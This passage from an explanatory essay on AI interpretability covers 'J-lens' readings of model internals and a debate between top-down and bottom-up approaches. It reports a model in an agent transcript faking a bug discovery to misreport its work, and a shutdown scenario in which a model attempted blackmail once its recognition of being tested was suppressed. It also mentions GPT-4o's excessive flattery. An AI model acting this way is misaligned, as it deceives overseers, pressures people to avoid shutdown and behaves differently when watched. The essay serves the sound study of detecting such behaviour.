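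In another test, researchers found the activity for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the part outside did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept it from influencing the J-space. So for these questions, the answers depend mostly on a small, readable part of the activity.

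A high-level variable may explain one behaviour and not another, so it needs support for the particular behaviour it is meant to explain. Asked about a Spanish passage, the model names Spanish as the language and Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. When the direction for "Spanish" is replaced by the one for "French", it names French and Victor Hugo, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. "The model represents the language as French" would therefore explain its answers to questions after the swap, but not its continuation of the text.

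Gurnee and colleagues also tracked J-lens readings through agent transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a large program, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception, so an investigator reading only the text would have noticed the change later.

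In another scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it remarked that the situation was a test. When researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the remarks fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So recognising that the scenario was artificial was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs.

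The J-lens describes only a single moment. When a list of animals changed to a list of colours, colour words replaced the animals in the J-space within a few words. When the words in a list were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of those already read at any time. The contents of the repairing agent's J-space at minute 20 can therefore influence minute 50 mainly through what the agent writes or does. Written reasoning also seems to replace some of what the J-space does. Suppressing the J-space reduced the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out the steps.

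With 25 words for each token, the agent's hour would yield 4.5 million words at a single layer, so an investigator would have to search for a few chosen words, such as "fake" or "failed". Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and concepts that take several tokens are hard to identify. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, so the absence of "fake" would not prove that the agent was honest.

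### From the top down

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on understanding the mechanisms inside AI models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers should start from high-level patterns instead. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect AI models to be similar, because they have huge numbers of parts with weak, non-linear connections.

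They also doubt that a large model could have a short explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, about a billion times as much space as a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They then cite three past results. One method for showing which parts of an image mattered to a network produced nearly the same pictures after researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

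Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so their assessment isn't independent.

The argument about terabytes is strong against a complete explanation of a model but much weaker against an explanation of one event, such as "three tests failed", which doesn't have to reproduce everything the model can do. The argument about rare cases also applies to their own approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out at least as much as a circuit does. In the web-agent study, steering along one direction worked less well when only the format of the list changed, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction could reverse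 its effect during a conversation. Knowing only that a direction works therefore gives little basis for predicting when it will stop working.

### From the bottom up

Knowing the mechanism can provide that basis. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from their bracket circuit that the model would fail on long lists. A high-level description of the model as "good at closing brackets" would not have suggested that failure.

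Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He observes that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of what they study, and thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious. In his view, complexity is a reason to look for better kinds of explanation. Deep theories have eventually led to new techniques in other sciences, and he lists cases in which analysing networks has already led to better models.

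Biologists also explain much of what animals do without referring to single cells, so the comparison with biology is less encouraging than it sounds. The bracket circuit comes from a small model trained on very short texts to be easy to interpret. Nobody has explained an hour of an agent's behaviour by building up from individual units.

Potts concedes that circuits played no publicly known part in fixing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after an update made it excessively flattering in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large-scale tests of its behaviour in the near term. He would still invest in studying its internals, because he expects these tests to become unreliable as the stakes rise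 and the situations become more adversarial. OpenAI's findings about Astra's reasoning suggest that his concern is reasonable.

The J-space results, which are newer than both essays, undermine the claim that studying models' internals has produced almost nothing. Suppressing a few directions revealed a cause of Sonnet's good behaviour that its outputs alone could not have confirmed. But the researchers found those directions by looking for activity that makes a model say particular words, and each direction spans many units. This approach is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to building up an explanation from single units and their connections.
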